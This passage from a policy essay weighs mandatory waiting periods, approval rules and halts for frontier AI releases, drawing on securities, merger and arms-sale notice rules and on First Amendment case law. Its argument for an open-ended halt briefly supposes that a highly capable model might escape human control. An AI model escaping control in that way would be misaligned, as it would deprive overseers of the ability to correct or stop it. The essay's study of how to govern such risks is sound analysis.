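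The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, and as of September, LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action. Even the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had not reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

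### Approval rules and the understaffed regulator

An approval rule moves the burden of proof to the developer. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes one for the largest AI projects, citing the American agencies that approve new drugs and aircraft. A developer would need permission before a large training run and again before deployment, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Hassabis's plan would eventually include something similar to the second approval.

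| Proposal | Who can stop a model | Who has to show what | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, or a court at its request | The agency shows one of four listed violations | The release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, at the Commerce Department's request | The department proves an imminent catastrophic risk | The release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | At the hearing, the Secretary shows adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk; in court, the developer shows that the order is unlawful | The release goes ahead, and any existing order lapses |
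| Approval rule | A regulator | The developer shows that the model is safe enough | The model stays barred |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and reviewers can prove that 3 of those are dangerous and that 70 of the other 95 are safe. That leaves 27 uncertain models, 2 dangerous and 25 safe. All 27 go ahead if the government has to prove danger, but all 27 are blocked under an approval rule, where developers have to prove safety.

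If L, the harm from a dangerous release, is $1 billion, the approval rule prevents $2 billion more harm, so it is the better rule only if holding back each of the 25 safe models costs less than $80 million on average. A delay of a few weeks could cost more than that for a company that earns billions of dollars a year from its best model. If L is $100 billion, the limit rises to $8 billion. People who expect catastrophes on that scale can therefore favour approval rules even if they think reviewers will make many mistakes.

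An understaffed regulator makes this trade worse, because every model it hasn't examined joins the uncertain group. This is Khan's serious objection to giving CAISI licensing power. If a model is banned only because the regulator hasn't examined it, the developer has no findings to challenge and the ban has no natural end. *Certified Safe* lists testing models reliably, deciding what a model must achieve before deployment, and keeping the administrative burden low among the main obstacles to its scheme.

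Supporters have some good answers. The rule could apply to only a handful of developers and filter out plainly safe models early. It could also take effect only once reviewers have the capacity. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the verification duty starts no sooner than a year after Commerce first licenses a verifier able to do the work. Developers could pay for the reviews, so funding for testing would grow with the industry, though this wouldn't create more experts.

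Congress could also set different defaults for different steps. If a regulator misses its deadline on a hosted model, the release could go ahead, since an official could still order its withdrawal. If it misses the deadline on a release of model weights, the bar could continue for one more fixed period, after which the regulator would have to justify it in court. A staff shortage would then delay only irreversible releases, and could not delay them indefinitely.

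### Halting until safety is shown

Some people think even an approval rule is too permissive, because it relies on regulators knowing what to test for. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at essentially every mental task, until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Companies could keep releasing weaker models during the ban.

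The best argument for an open-ended halt is that safety research doesn't produce results on a fixed schedule. If nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a highly capable model would escape human control, then d is close to zero after both 30 and 90 days. A fixed period would then delay development without producing the knowledge that was supposed to justify it. An open-ended halt would last until researchers had that knowledge.

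A halt that lasts until scientists reach a consensus has no fixed end, so nobody can estimate in advance how much would be lost. Scientists may never reach a consensus, and if they learn mainly by studying more capable models, the halt would slow the research needed to reach one. It would also have to bind developers in other countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. Amodei favours slowing down instead. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment.

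Amodei also believes that developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Supporters of a halt would instead bar developers from proceeding until people outside the companies were convinced that it was safe.

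## The case against mandatory delay

Mandatory delay would require someone to decide when outsiders were convinced, and its opponents distrust whoever that would be. Few of them think advanced AI is harmless. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI, calls the catastrophic risks serious and agrees that the government had to act on them. The objection is to what a review becomes once officials run it.

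### How a review becomes a licence

Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review in June 2026 and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to an analysis in Just Security, this ruled out an "FDA for AI", a regulator that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that it would lead to a licensing system anyway. By June 26, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest model, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a few companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also concluded that the framework was voluntary in name only.

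Ball argues in *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what would make a powerful model safe enough to release. Until somebody wrote a standard, officials would say no to every developer. Officials also have an incentive to refuse, because people will blame them if a release goes badly, but hardly anyone will notice the good that a delayed model would have done. A developer could ignore a request to wait, but it will probably treat the request as an order because it wants government contracts and export licences.

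In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026), Kristian Stout praised the order for rejecting licensing but warned that a review based on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later". A future administration might use it to press developers about lawful content or to delay tools that defenders need. Stout also doubts that each release needs its own review. If models get better at finding software flaws gradually, any single release adds little danger, which would make L small in the test for whether a delay is worthwhile. That is a fair point about most releases, but a gradual improvement can still take a model past an important threshold, such as being able to complete an attack without expert help.

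A statute could prevent much of this by publishing the standard and, as in OpenAI's blueprint, ending the wait automatically. The executive order had no firm deadline even for deciding whether a model was covered. The events of June are therefore a stronger argument against informal review than against a fixed waiting period.

Supporters of a wait without a veto still have a problem, because the White House pressure that Mowshowitz counts on to make the wait effective is the same pressure that Ball calls licensing. A law that gave developers a firm right to release on day 31 would weaken that pressure and would also lower s, the chance that a discovery changes what happens.

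### Who can afford to wait

The same delay is much harder on a start-up than on a large developer. A start-up that has $60 million left and spends $10 million a month would use up a sixth of its money during a 30-day wait, before the new model earned anything. A large developer would go on selling its older models, and it has lawyers who know the reviewers. Stout expects a bottleneck that only the best-funded companies can get through. He compares it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s plan for encryption hardware whose keys the government would have held, and to that decade's export controls on cryptography. He thinks such security rules can protect established companies and slow innovation long before anyone admits it.

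The White House gave this complaint some support by previewing its review framework to a select group of technology companies in August 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations. Twenty-eight organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They warned that sharing the rules with only the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and help them capture the regulator.

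Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, went to court for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covered among the things the public didn't know. A small developer might therefore not know whether it was supposed to give notice.

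The coalition asked the White House to publish its rules for reviewing models, not to stop the reviews, and accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts for security. Publishing the rules would remove the advantage of inside knowledge, but richer companies would still have an edge. Legislators usually deal with the cost by exempting small companies, as both Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act do. Exemptions are awkward for irreversible steps, because a start-up's published weights are no easier to recall than a large company's. It would make more sense to cover both, pay for the start-up's testing, and give it an answer sooner.

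Letting a few hundred trusted users try a model during the waiting period also gives them an advantage over competitors who lack it. Ball worries about this on a larger scale, because the first organisations to get access are likely to be ones that already have a great deal of economic and political power, including the federal government.

### Whoever controls the clock

A reviewer who can delay a valuable product can demand something in return for letting it go ahead. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials would hold models "hostage for political concessions", for example by demanding to know why a model's output conflicts with federal policy. It prefers the voluntary testing that CAISI already does.

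Anthropic's experience makes the fear credible. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it resisted military use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A federal judge ruled in August that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, treated the decision as a warning about flimsy security allegations against businesses.

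The Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, objected that other models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary tests. EFF left open whether the government meant to punish Anthropic or had simply made a bad security decision. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, objected to singling out one company's models.

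The legal basis was also weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries but restricted foreign nationals everywhere. It also questions whether answering a customer's prompt counts as exporting a model, since the customer never sees the weights.

The government did all this without a notice rule. Officials who want to punish a developer already have the means, so a waiting period would add less to their power than opponents fear. It would still give them another opportunity, when the developer has a finished model but no revenue from it. The best protection is to limit their discretion. If every developer waits the same number of days from a dated notice, and any extension requires a published reason, officials will find it difficult to favour one company over another. A power to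 block requires more judgment and is easier to abuse, so the danger of political misuse is a stronger argument against a veto than against a waiting period. Some people who condemn the June action still want a veto. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the resulting system the worst version of licensing, but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

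### Acting after release

Ball thinks developers learn how to make models safe mainly by releasing them. Anthropic's withdrawn model had very restrictive safeguards, and data from many real users would probably have shown the company how to loosen them without making the model more dangerous. Gans's model supports that reasoning for any step the developer can reverse.

Ball also argues that models are a poor thing to regulate. Developers produce many of them, and future models may keep learning after release, with weights that change weekly or even hourly and differ between users. A 30-day wait for each version would make such a product impossible, and a wait for only the first version wouldn't cover anything the model learned later. OpenAI's plan for separate re-evaluation thresholds would help, but someone would still have to detect when a constantly changing model had crossed one.

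*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as organisations instead. In a later essay, Ball adds government-certified private auditors, who would check whether a company follows its own safety framework and how it controls automated AI research. The law could require their approval, or reward it with some protection from lawsuits. Auditors could examine internal use, which a rule about releases doesn't cover. Ball admits that the auditors would at first hold companies to standards the companies wrote themselves, but replies that nobody else yet knows how to write better ones. Auditors already inside a company might also make a short wait more useful, because they wouldn't spend the first week learning how the model works.

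The other remedies, such as a regulator ordering a model's withdrawal, depend on somebody finding out what went wrong. The EU requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes underreporting. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing code, and has not said whether it told EU officials about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suspects that underreporting is partly due to uncertainty about what the law covers.

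Liability, the duty to pay for harm, encourages developers to be careful before release without delaying anyone. But a company can't pay more than it has. A developer worth $2 billion would lose everything in either a $2 billion disaster or a $200 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to avoid the larger disaster. Victims would also have to show which model caused the harm, which could be difficult after other people have copied and altered it.

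For most hosted releases, where L is fairly small, these remedies are a good alternative to delay. They are much less effective once weights are published, so the case for exempting open-weight releases would have to rest on the benefits of openness or the drawbacks of delay.

### The First Amendment

A prior restraint is a government order that stops expression in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government hadn't justified stopping them. It is unclear whether releasing an AI model counts as expression. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a paper generally favourable to approval rules, answer separately for the different parts of a model:

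- **Algorithms** probably have protection, because engineers write them, read them and discuss them with one another.
- **Weights** probably don't. They are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and no engineer uses them to explain an idea to another.
- **Outputs** probably have protection when a person uses the model to say something, although the model itself has no speech rights.

Much of this rests on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a researcher who needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. EFF, which challenged those controls, says the courts established that "code is speech". Mark and Scher read the case more narrowly, as protecting code that a researcher used to communicate with other people. As they note, the case isn't binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether code is speech.

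Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues more broadly that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers exercise editorial control, much as newspapers do, when they choose training data and safeguards. If that is correct, a rule that kept a hosted model offline for a month would burden its users' rights as well as its developer's, even if the weights weren't speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights uncertain but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent decisions have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

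The main source for those protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland convicted Ronald Freedman of showing a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, though it agreed that the film would have received a licence. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the system could suppress films for too long before a judge reviewed them. The Court held that the censor must approve a film or go to court within a short fixed period, that the censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film, and that a judge must decide promptly. Mark and Scher add clear standards for approval, which other cases require.

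These safeguards would be a serious obstacle to a typical approval rule, under which the developer must prove safety and an understaffed regulator can delay a release indefinitely. Anthropic's leaked bill fits *Freedman* much better because it includes the court procedure and burden of proof that its critics disliked. The FRONTIER Act falls in between, since most court challenges would have to wait for a final order but a developer could raise a First Amendment claim at once. The private negotiations that brought Anthropic's model back on July 1 had none of these safeguards. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* objects that they involved no published standard and no means of review.

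A short wait without a veto has better prospects in court, because the government has no refusal to defend and the release goes ahead if officials do nothing. *Freedman* also allows a brief restraint that keeps things as they are until a judge can rule. A law could therefore require a wait of a few weeks and let the government seek a court order before the wait ends.

A rule can still be unlawful even if it gives officials no veto. In *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a permit requirement for people who went door to door promoting a cause, even though the permits were free and officials issued them routinely. In 2005, a federal appeals court rejected a rule in Dearborn, Michigan, that required 30 days' notice of a march. A court might tolerate a delay for AI more readily, because marchers often need to respond to the news within days, whereas a model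 released a month late can usually do everything it could have done before.

Whether a mandatory wait is constitutional would depend largely on what triggers it. According to Mark and Scher, a rule that doesn't depend on what the speech is about needs only a substantial connection to an important government interest, and *Freedman*'s safeguards don't apply. Courts have often upheld limits on software because of what it does, including limits on code for making untraceable guns. A uniform wait for every model above some level of computing power would probably qualify for this more lenient test. A wait that depended on whether a model would explain how to make a biological weapon might not, because it would depend on the content of the answers. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. That is difficult but possible, as in 2010, when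 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that they were about to attack. Mark and Scher think judges would accept this reasoning more readily for biological weapons than for loss of control over AI, which judges may find too speculative.

Notice requirements could also face a legal challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test. Requiring confidential notice to a regulator is probably legally safer than requiring developers to publish the government's findings and their own response, as OpenAI proposes.

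The lawsuits of 2026 give little guidance on a neutral waiting period. The August ruling for Anthropic was based on retaliation. Legion LegalTech, a software company, sued on June 23 to overturn the Commerce Department's order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that the models were "informational materials", a category that American sanctions law protects. It filed 11 days after the order, and Anthropic's model was back online eight days after that. With a 30-day wait, court review would have to be similarly fast to help a developer.

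## What waiting periods did for securities, mergers and arms sales

Courts might well accept a short waiting period for AI models, but that doesn't mean anyone would make good use of it. Three older American rules give some evidence of how waiting periods are used. A company selling shares to the public, two companies that want to merge, and a president selling weapons abroad must all give notice and wait. If nobody acts in time, the step goes ahead, as it does after the 30-day wait before trials of a new drug. Merger review changes some deals every year, but Congress has never used its formal power to stop an arms sale, and companies selling shares usually waive the time limit.

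### Securities: a time limit that companies waive

Before 1933, dealers could sell new shares to people who knew almost nothing about the company. The Securities Act of that year required companies to file a registration statement describing the business, its finances and the securities on offer. Nobody may sell the securities until the statement takes effect. In *Gilligan Will Co v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a federal appeals court described the Act's main purpose as protecting investors by making companies register this information.

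Under section 8(a), the statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, or sooner if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agrees. The statute, in OpenJurist's *15 USC 77h*, requires the SEC to consider how much the public already knows about the company, how easily investors can understand the securities, and the public interest before shortening the wait. Congress apparently wanted the 20 days to give investors time to read the statement and officials time to check it. If the company amends the statement before it takes effect, the 20 days start again.

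On paper, the SEC must find any problem within 20 days or let the offering go ahead. In practice, companies typically include a "delaying amendment", a sentence that postpones the effective date until the SEC declares the filing effective, as Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Status During US Government Shutdown* explains. The staff decide whether to give the filing a full review, a targeted review or none. If they have comments, the company answers them and revises the filing. Once the staff are satisfied, the SEC "accelerates" the effective date, usually to a day that suits the company. The timing therefore depends on the staff's comments rather than the 20-day limit. By voluntarily including the amendment, companies have turned a notice rule into something close to an approval rule.

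Companies give up the right to go ahead after 20 days because using it is risky. If the SEC finds that a registration statement is materially false or leaves out something important, it can hold a hearing and issue a stop order, which suspends the statement (PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §77h*). While the order stands, it is illegal even to offer the securities, according to the text of section 5 published by GovInfo. Few investors would want shares that the regulator was about to challenge. Companies also like to set the price just before they start selling, but a company relying on the 20 days traditionally had to file its final price and then wait while the market moved.

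The SEC later stopped most advance review for companies that investors already follow closely. These "well-known seasoned issuers" can file certain registration statements that take effect as soon as they are filed. The exemption fits the criteria in section 8(a), since 20 more days of reading adds little when a company has been publishing audited accounts for years. A similar exemption for established AI developers would be harder to defend, because a developer's record is a much weaker guide to what its next model can do than a company's record is to its next share offering.

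During the 2025 government shutdown, the 20 days could run without SEC review. From October 1, the SEC would not review or accelerate registration statements, although its filing system stayed open, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Implications of Government Shutdown on Securities Transactions* (2025). Well-known issuers could proceed as usual. Other companies could wait for the staff to return, or remove the delaying amendment and go ahead after 20 days.

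On October 9, the SEC made the second choice easier. It let companies going public leave the price out of their registration statements and still have them take effect automatically, according to Fenwick's *SEC Allows Registration Statements to Take Effect During Government Shutdown* (2025). The SEC had stopped reviewing offerings during the shutdown, so the change removed an obstacle to going public without review.

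Companies filed more than 900 registration statements during the 43-day shutdown, according to Goodwin's *Division of Corporation Finance Guidance on Operations After the Government Shutdown* (2025). That figure doesn't show how many took effect without review, because companies could file and keep the delaying amendment. When the staff returned, they took up the backlog in the order the filings had arrived (DLA Piper's *SEC publishes filing guidance following end of government shutdown* (2025)). Statements filed without a delaying amendment could still take effect after 20 days, even if the staff hadn't reached them (Lewis Brisbois' *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Issues Guidance Following Government Shutdown* (2025)).

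As its supporters would want, the default kept the market open while a political dispute closed the regulator's office. A strict approval rule would have closed the market too. But for six weeks, filings received almost no official scrutiny during their 20-day wait. That is tolerable for securities because investors can sue over false statements and a stop order can halt further sales. If CAISI closed for six weeks under a similar rule, developers could publish the weights of several unexamined models, and no later order could recover them.

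### Mergers: a wait that the regulator can extend

Congress created the merger rule because completed mergers were hard to undo. The best-known example is El Paso Natural Gas, which was California's only out-of-state gas supplier when it bought Pacific Northwest Pipeline, a company hoping to compete there. The government sued on July 22, 1957, as Justice Douglas recounted in a later Supreme Court opinion. In 1964, the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give up the company "without delay". Three years later, the Court threw out a settlement that would not have restored competition in California, and the dispute returned to the Court in *Utah Public Service Commission v. El Paso Natural Gas Co* (1969). A lower court issued a divestiture decree in June 1972 and was still adjusting its terms in January 1975 (*United States of America vs. El Paso Natural Gas Company*, 1975).

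Baer (1996), who then ran the competition bureau of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), says the whole process took 17 years. By one estimate, El Paso made $10 million in profit each year it kept the company. That gave it a reason to prolong the case, and other merging companies had the same incentive. They could close a deal before officials heard about it, combine the staff and equipment, and then litigate slowly. Between 1956 and 1971, the government challenged 167 mergers but asked for a preliminary injunction in only 50. Baer also cites a study by the economist Kenneth Elzinga, who judged the eventual remedy unsuccessful or deficient in 90% of the cases he examined. In three of the four cases with a good result, the government had stopped the merger before it closed.

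The FTC had already set up its own programme for advance reporting of mergers in 1969, but it had no authority to make the companies wait. Even when officials learned of a deal before it closed, they didn't have time to gather evidence and prepare a court case. According to Baer, the programme proved inadequate. It is the closest merger precedent for the state AI laws that require a report on the day of release. Such a report would do little about published weights, because it would also leave officials too little time to act beforehand.

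The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 added the wait. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The companies notify both the FTC and the Department of Justice (DOJ). The agencies generally can't reveal the filing to the public.
2. For the next 30 days, in most cases, the companies may not complete the merger. An agency can end the wait early if they ask.
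3. If the agency wants to know more, it issues a "second request" for documents and data. The companies must then keep waiting until they have substantially complied, and usually for another 30 days after that.
4. If the agency still objects, it can negotiate changes or ask a federal court to block the merger. If it does neither, the companies may go ahead.

Step 3 reversed the old incentive, because a company that is slow to hand over documents now delays only its own merger. Baer reported that the agencies got cooperation they had rarely seen when investigating completed deals.

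Most mergers never receive a second request. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, companies notified the agencies of 2,006 transactions, and a second request was possible in 1,944 of them, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Second Request Pulse*. The agencies opened an initial investigation in about 9.7% of these and issued 41 second requests, or 2.1%. The year before, they issued 59, or 3%, as Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart (2026) report in *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*.

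In fiscal 2025, the agencies took 18 enforcement actions, some of them on deals that companies had reported the year before. The FTC brought eight, including one against a deal outside the reporting system. The other ten appear in the Department of Justice's *DOJ and FTC Issue Fiscal Year 2025 Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* (2026).

| What happened | FTC | DOJ |
|---|---|---|
| The agency sued | 3 | 2 |
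| The agency and the companies settled without a contested case | 3 | 2 |
| The companies dropped the deal before a lawsuit | 2 | 2 |
| The companies restructured the deal | 0 | 4 |

Thirteen of the 18 ended without a contested lawsuit, and the DOJ later settled both of the cases it had started, so most of the effect came from companies changing their plans. The companies knew that the agency they were negotiating with could take them to court, so the fact that few of these outcomes needed a judge is not strong support for a wait without a veto. When the FTC decided to seek an injunction against Questar's purchase of a stake in Kern River, a potential competitor in supplying gas to Salt Lake City, the parties abandoned the deal within months. Baer contrasts this with the 17 years that El Paso took, though as an FTC official he had an interest in presenting the law as a success.

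The fixed 30-day wait works mainly as a filter. About 98% of deals go through after a short wait, and the rest face a long one. The FTC has estimated that a second request costs $4.3 million on average and adds 7.9 months, according to Mondaq's *Merger Filing Update*. At that average, the 41 requests of fiscal 2025 would have cost companies about $176 million, not counting losses from delay. Akin's *Agency Time Report* (2026) found that investigations became much shorter at the end of 2025, though some of those still took about eight months. Using merger review to argue that a 30-day limit is enough would leave out the difficult cases, which get far more than 30 days.

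Even the extended limit is flexible, because the companies and the agency can agree to a longer one. As with securities, companies will give a regulator more time if the alternative is a fight with it. On December 2, 2026, the FTC and several states sued to block the uniform company Cintas from buying its competitor UniFirst for $5.5 billion, two months after both companies had certified that they had complied with their second requests (Robinson 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*). The law normally adds only 30 days after that certification, so the companies had presumably agreed to wait. Such agreements are common enough that the DOJ published a new model version in 2026 (Law360, *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews*).

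The agencies have sometimes made harmless deals wait longer than necessary. They stopped granting requests to end merger waiting periods early in February 2021 and resumed only in February 2025, according to American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026). They granted 265 requests in the rest of fiscal 2025, compared with 1,100 to 1,200 a year from 2016 to 2019. An AI law could avoid this by ending the wait automatically once reviewers had finished their tests and found no problems.

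### What happened when smaller mergers became exempt

A count of the deals that an agency challenges leaves out the ones that companies never propose. A change in the law made it possible to estimate their number. In 2000, Congress raised the minimum deal size for reporting from $15 million to $50 million, with later adjustments. The change took effect in 2001 and exempted many smaller deals from the notice requirement (*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*). The same legal standard applied to these mergers as before, and the agencies could still challenge them, but they had to find out about them first.

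In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared newly exempt deals with deals that the change didn't affect. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the reduced scrutiny. If that is right, the old rule had been preventing many mergers that never appeared in enforcement statistics.

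Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, fairly objected that the study didn't show what these mergers did to competition. Many mergers between small competitors are harmless or even useful, and a rule that discouraged those did harm. Research on kidney dialysis partly answers this objection. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, dialysis mergers exempt from notice almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and made care worse. Reporting every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced benefits of roughly $2 billion at a cost of about $10 million. The same ratio wouldn't apply everywhere, because this is one industry, and one in which poor care can kill.

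Wollmann's result is evidence that notice can itself lower p, the chance in the earlier test that a step is dangerous, but the effect might be weaker for AI. A company usually knows when it is buying a competitor, and its lawyers can predict how the agencies will view the deal. A developer may not know that its model has a dangerous ability until somebody tests for it. Notice is more likely to deter a developer from skipping its own tests or releasing a model with a known problem than to prevent problems that nobody expected.

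The size threshold also shows that a waiting period's effect depends heavily on what triggers it. The agencies are now asking whether the rules should cover "reverse acquihires", in which one company hires another's key employees and licenses its technology without formally buying the company. AI developers would look for similar gaps in any definition based on computing power or revenue.

The required contents of merger notices have also become a legal problem. In 2024, the FTC adopted a longer form that it estimated would cost companies roughly three times as much to complete as the old one, according to Mondaq. The form took effect in February 2025, and a federal court in Texas struck it down a year later. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judge held that the FTC had to show that the benefits reasonably outweighed the costs. The FTC could not name one illegal merger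 in the old form's 46 years that the new form would have prevented. The judge also noted that 92% of reported deals prompt no investigation, so nearly all the companies completing the longer form would gain nothing from it.

The FTC appealed, but the appeals court has put the case on hold until December 31, 2026 while the agencies consider public comments on a replacement (Epstein Becker Green, *HSR Form Dispute*, 2026). Companies have gone back to the old form, though they may still use the new one. An AI regulator that wrote its own notice form could face the same demand for evidence, and it would have no 46-year record to search. Congress could reduce that risk by listing the required contents in the law.

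The agencies also enforce the filing rules. In fiscal 2025, they filed three complaints over violations of the Act itself, such as failing to file or withholding required information. According to Robinson, a court was due in December 2026 to consider a proposed $250 million penalty against the investment firm KKR for alleged filing violations.

Experts disagree about whether 30 days is still long enough for the initial merger review. Companies reported 861 transactions in fiscal 1979, less than half the recent number. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, has argued for a longer wait because deals are now more numerous and more complex, and a bill introduced in 2022 would have extended it to 120 days for most of them. AI reviewers could examine every case closely because they would have far fewer, since a handful of developers release most frontier models. But merger officials can draw on decades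 of economic research and past cases, while AI testers have much less to draw on when a model does something new.

### Arms sales: a power that Congress can't easily use

Congress gave itself a waiting period for large weapons sales. The president must formally notify Congress 30 days before concluding a sale of major defence equipment worth $14 million or more. For NATO members and five other close partners, the notice period is 15 days and the size thresholds are higher. Congress can prohibit the sale during that time by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. It has never blocked a sale this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (Kerr, 2024) and its March 2025 update.

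Congress can block an arms sale by joint resolution, but the president, who proposed the sale, can veto it. Opponents must therefore persuade both houses to vote on the resolution and then win two-thirds of each to override the veto. The waiting period also continues while Congress is in recess.

Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986. Ronald Reagan proposed on April 8 to sell Saudi Arabia a large package of missiles. By May 7, 29 days later, the Senate had voted against the sale 73 to 22 and the House 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution. On June 5, the Senate voted 66 to 34 in favor of overriding the veto, one vote short of the required two-thirds, and most of the sale went ahead.

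The president can also waive the wait by stating in the notice that an emergency requires an immediate sale in the interests of national security. The administration must explain the emergency to Congress in detail, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. In May 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency covering 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Four weeks later, the Senate voted to prohibit all 22, but the administration was already free to complete them. The House passed three of the Senate's resolutions, Donald Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The Biden administration used the same power for sales to Ukraine and Israel.

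The waiting period has therefore not formally stopped any sale, but notice seems to have changed some deals. When he issued his veto in 1986, Reagan dropped the most controversial items from the sale, 200 Stinger launchers and 600 reloads. In 1981, he had persuaded the Senate to accept a sale of radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia by making written commitments about it. Congress later required him by law to certify, before delivery, that those commitments had been met. In 2016, an attempt to block a sale of F-16 fighters to Pakistan failed, but members of Congress also objected to subsidising it. The State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, and Pakistan let the offer expire.

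Much of the bargaining happens before the formal period starts. Under an informal system dating from 1976, the State Department confidentially tells the foreign affairs committees about a planned sale, now usually 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. Members can ask questions or place a "hold". The department generally won't send the formal notice while a serious hold remains, although it legally can.

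These holds are the best evidence in the three regimes that notice can work without a usable veto. A member of Congress can delay a sale for weeks or months even with almost no chance of passing a resolution against it. The department has reasons to listen, because it needs the same committees for its budget and other business, and because it can change a proposal without embarrassing a foreign government while the proposal is still private. AI developers that depend on the government might defer to reviewers in the same way, which is the informal licensing that Dean Ball objects to. Holds are weakest when the president cares most about a sale, because the president can ignore them or declare an emergency.

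The Congressional Research Service concludes that opposition has affected the timing and contents of some sales and may have discouraged presidents from proposing others. The size of this informal effect is hard to estimate, and nobody has measured it the way Wollmann measured the effect of merger notice.

### Which features changed outcomes

Mergers and arms sales both usually have a 30-day wait, but the merger rule regularly changes outcomes and the arms sales rule does so only occasionally, so the length of the wait explains very little. The merger agencies can keep the period from expiring while they still lack information. Congress can't do this with an arms sale, and the SEC couldn't do it during the shutdown unless a company had left its delaying amendment in place. OpenAI's blueprint, which lets the developer release a model if the deadline is missed, would be considerably stronger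 if the days counted only while CAISI had full access to the model and answers to its questions. The law could still set a maximum total wait, which merger review effectively lacks.

Reviewers also need a realistic way to act on an objection. The FTC or the DOJ needs to convince one judge to block a merger, while opponents of an arms sale need two-thirds of both houses of Congress. The agencies seldom go to court because a believable threat of a lawsuit persuades most companies to negotiate. This supports a rule between OpenAI's plan and full licensing that lets the developer proceed by default but allows the government to ask a court for a quick order before the wait ends. Anthropic's leaked bill provides for court action but no waiting period, and its requirement of an imminent catastrophe might be too hard to meet for the threat of a lawsuit to persuade any developer.

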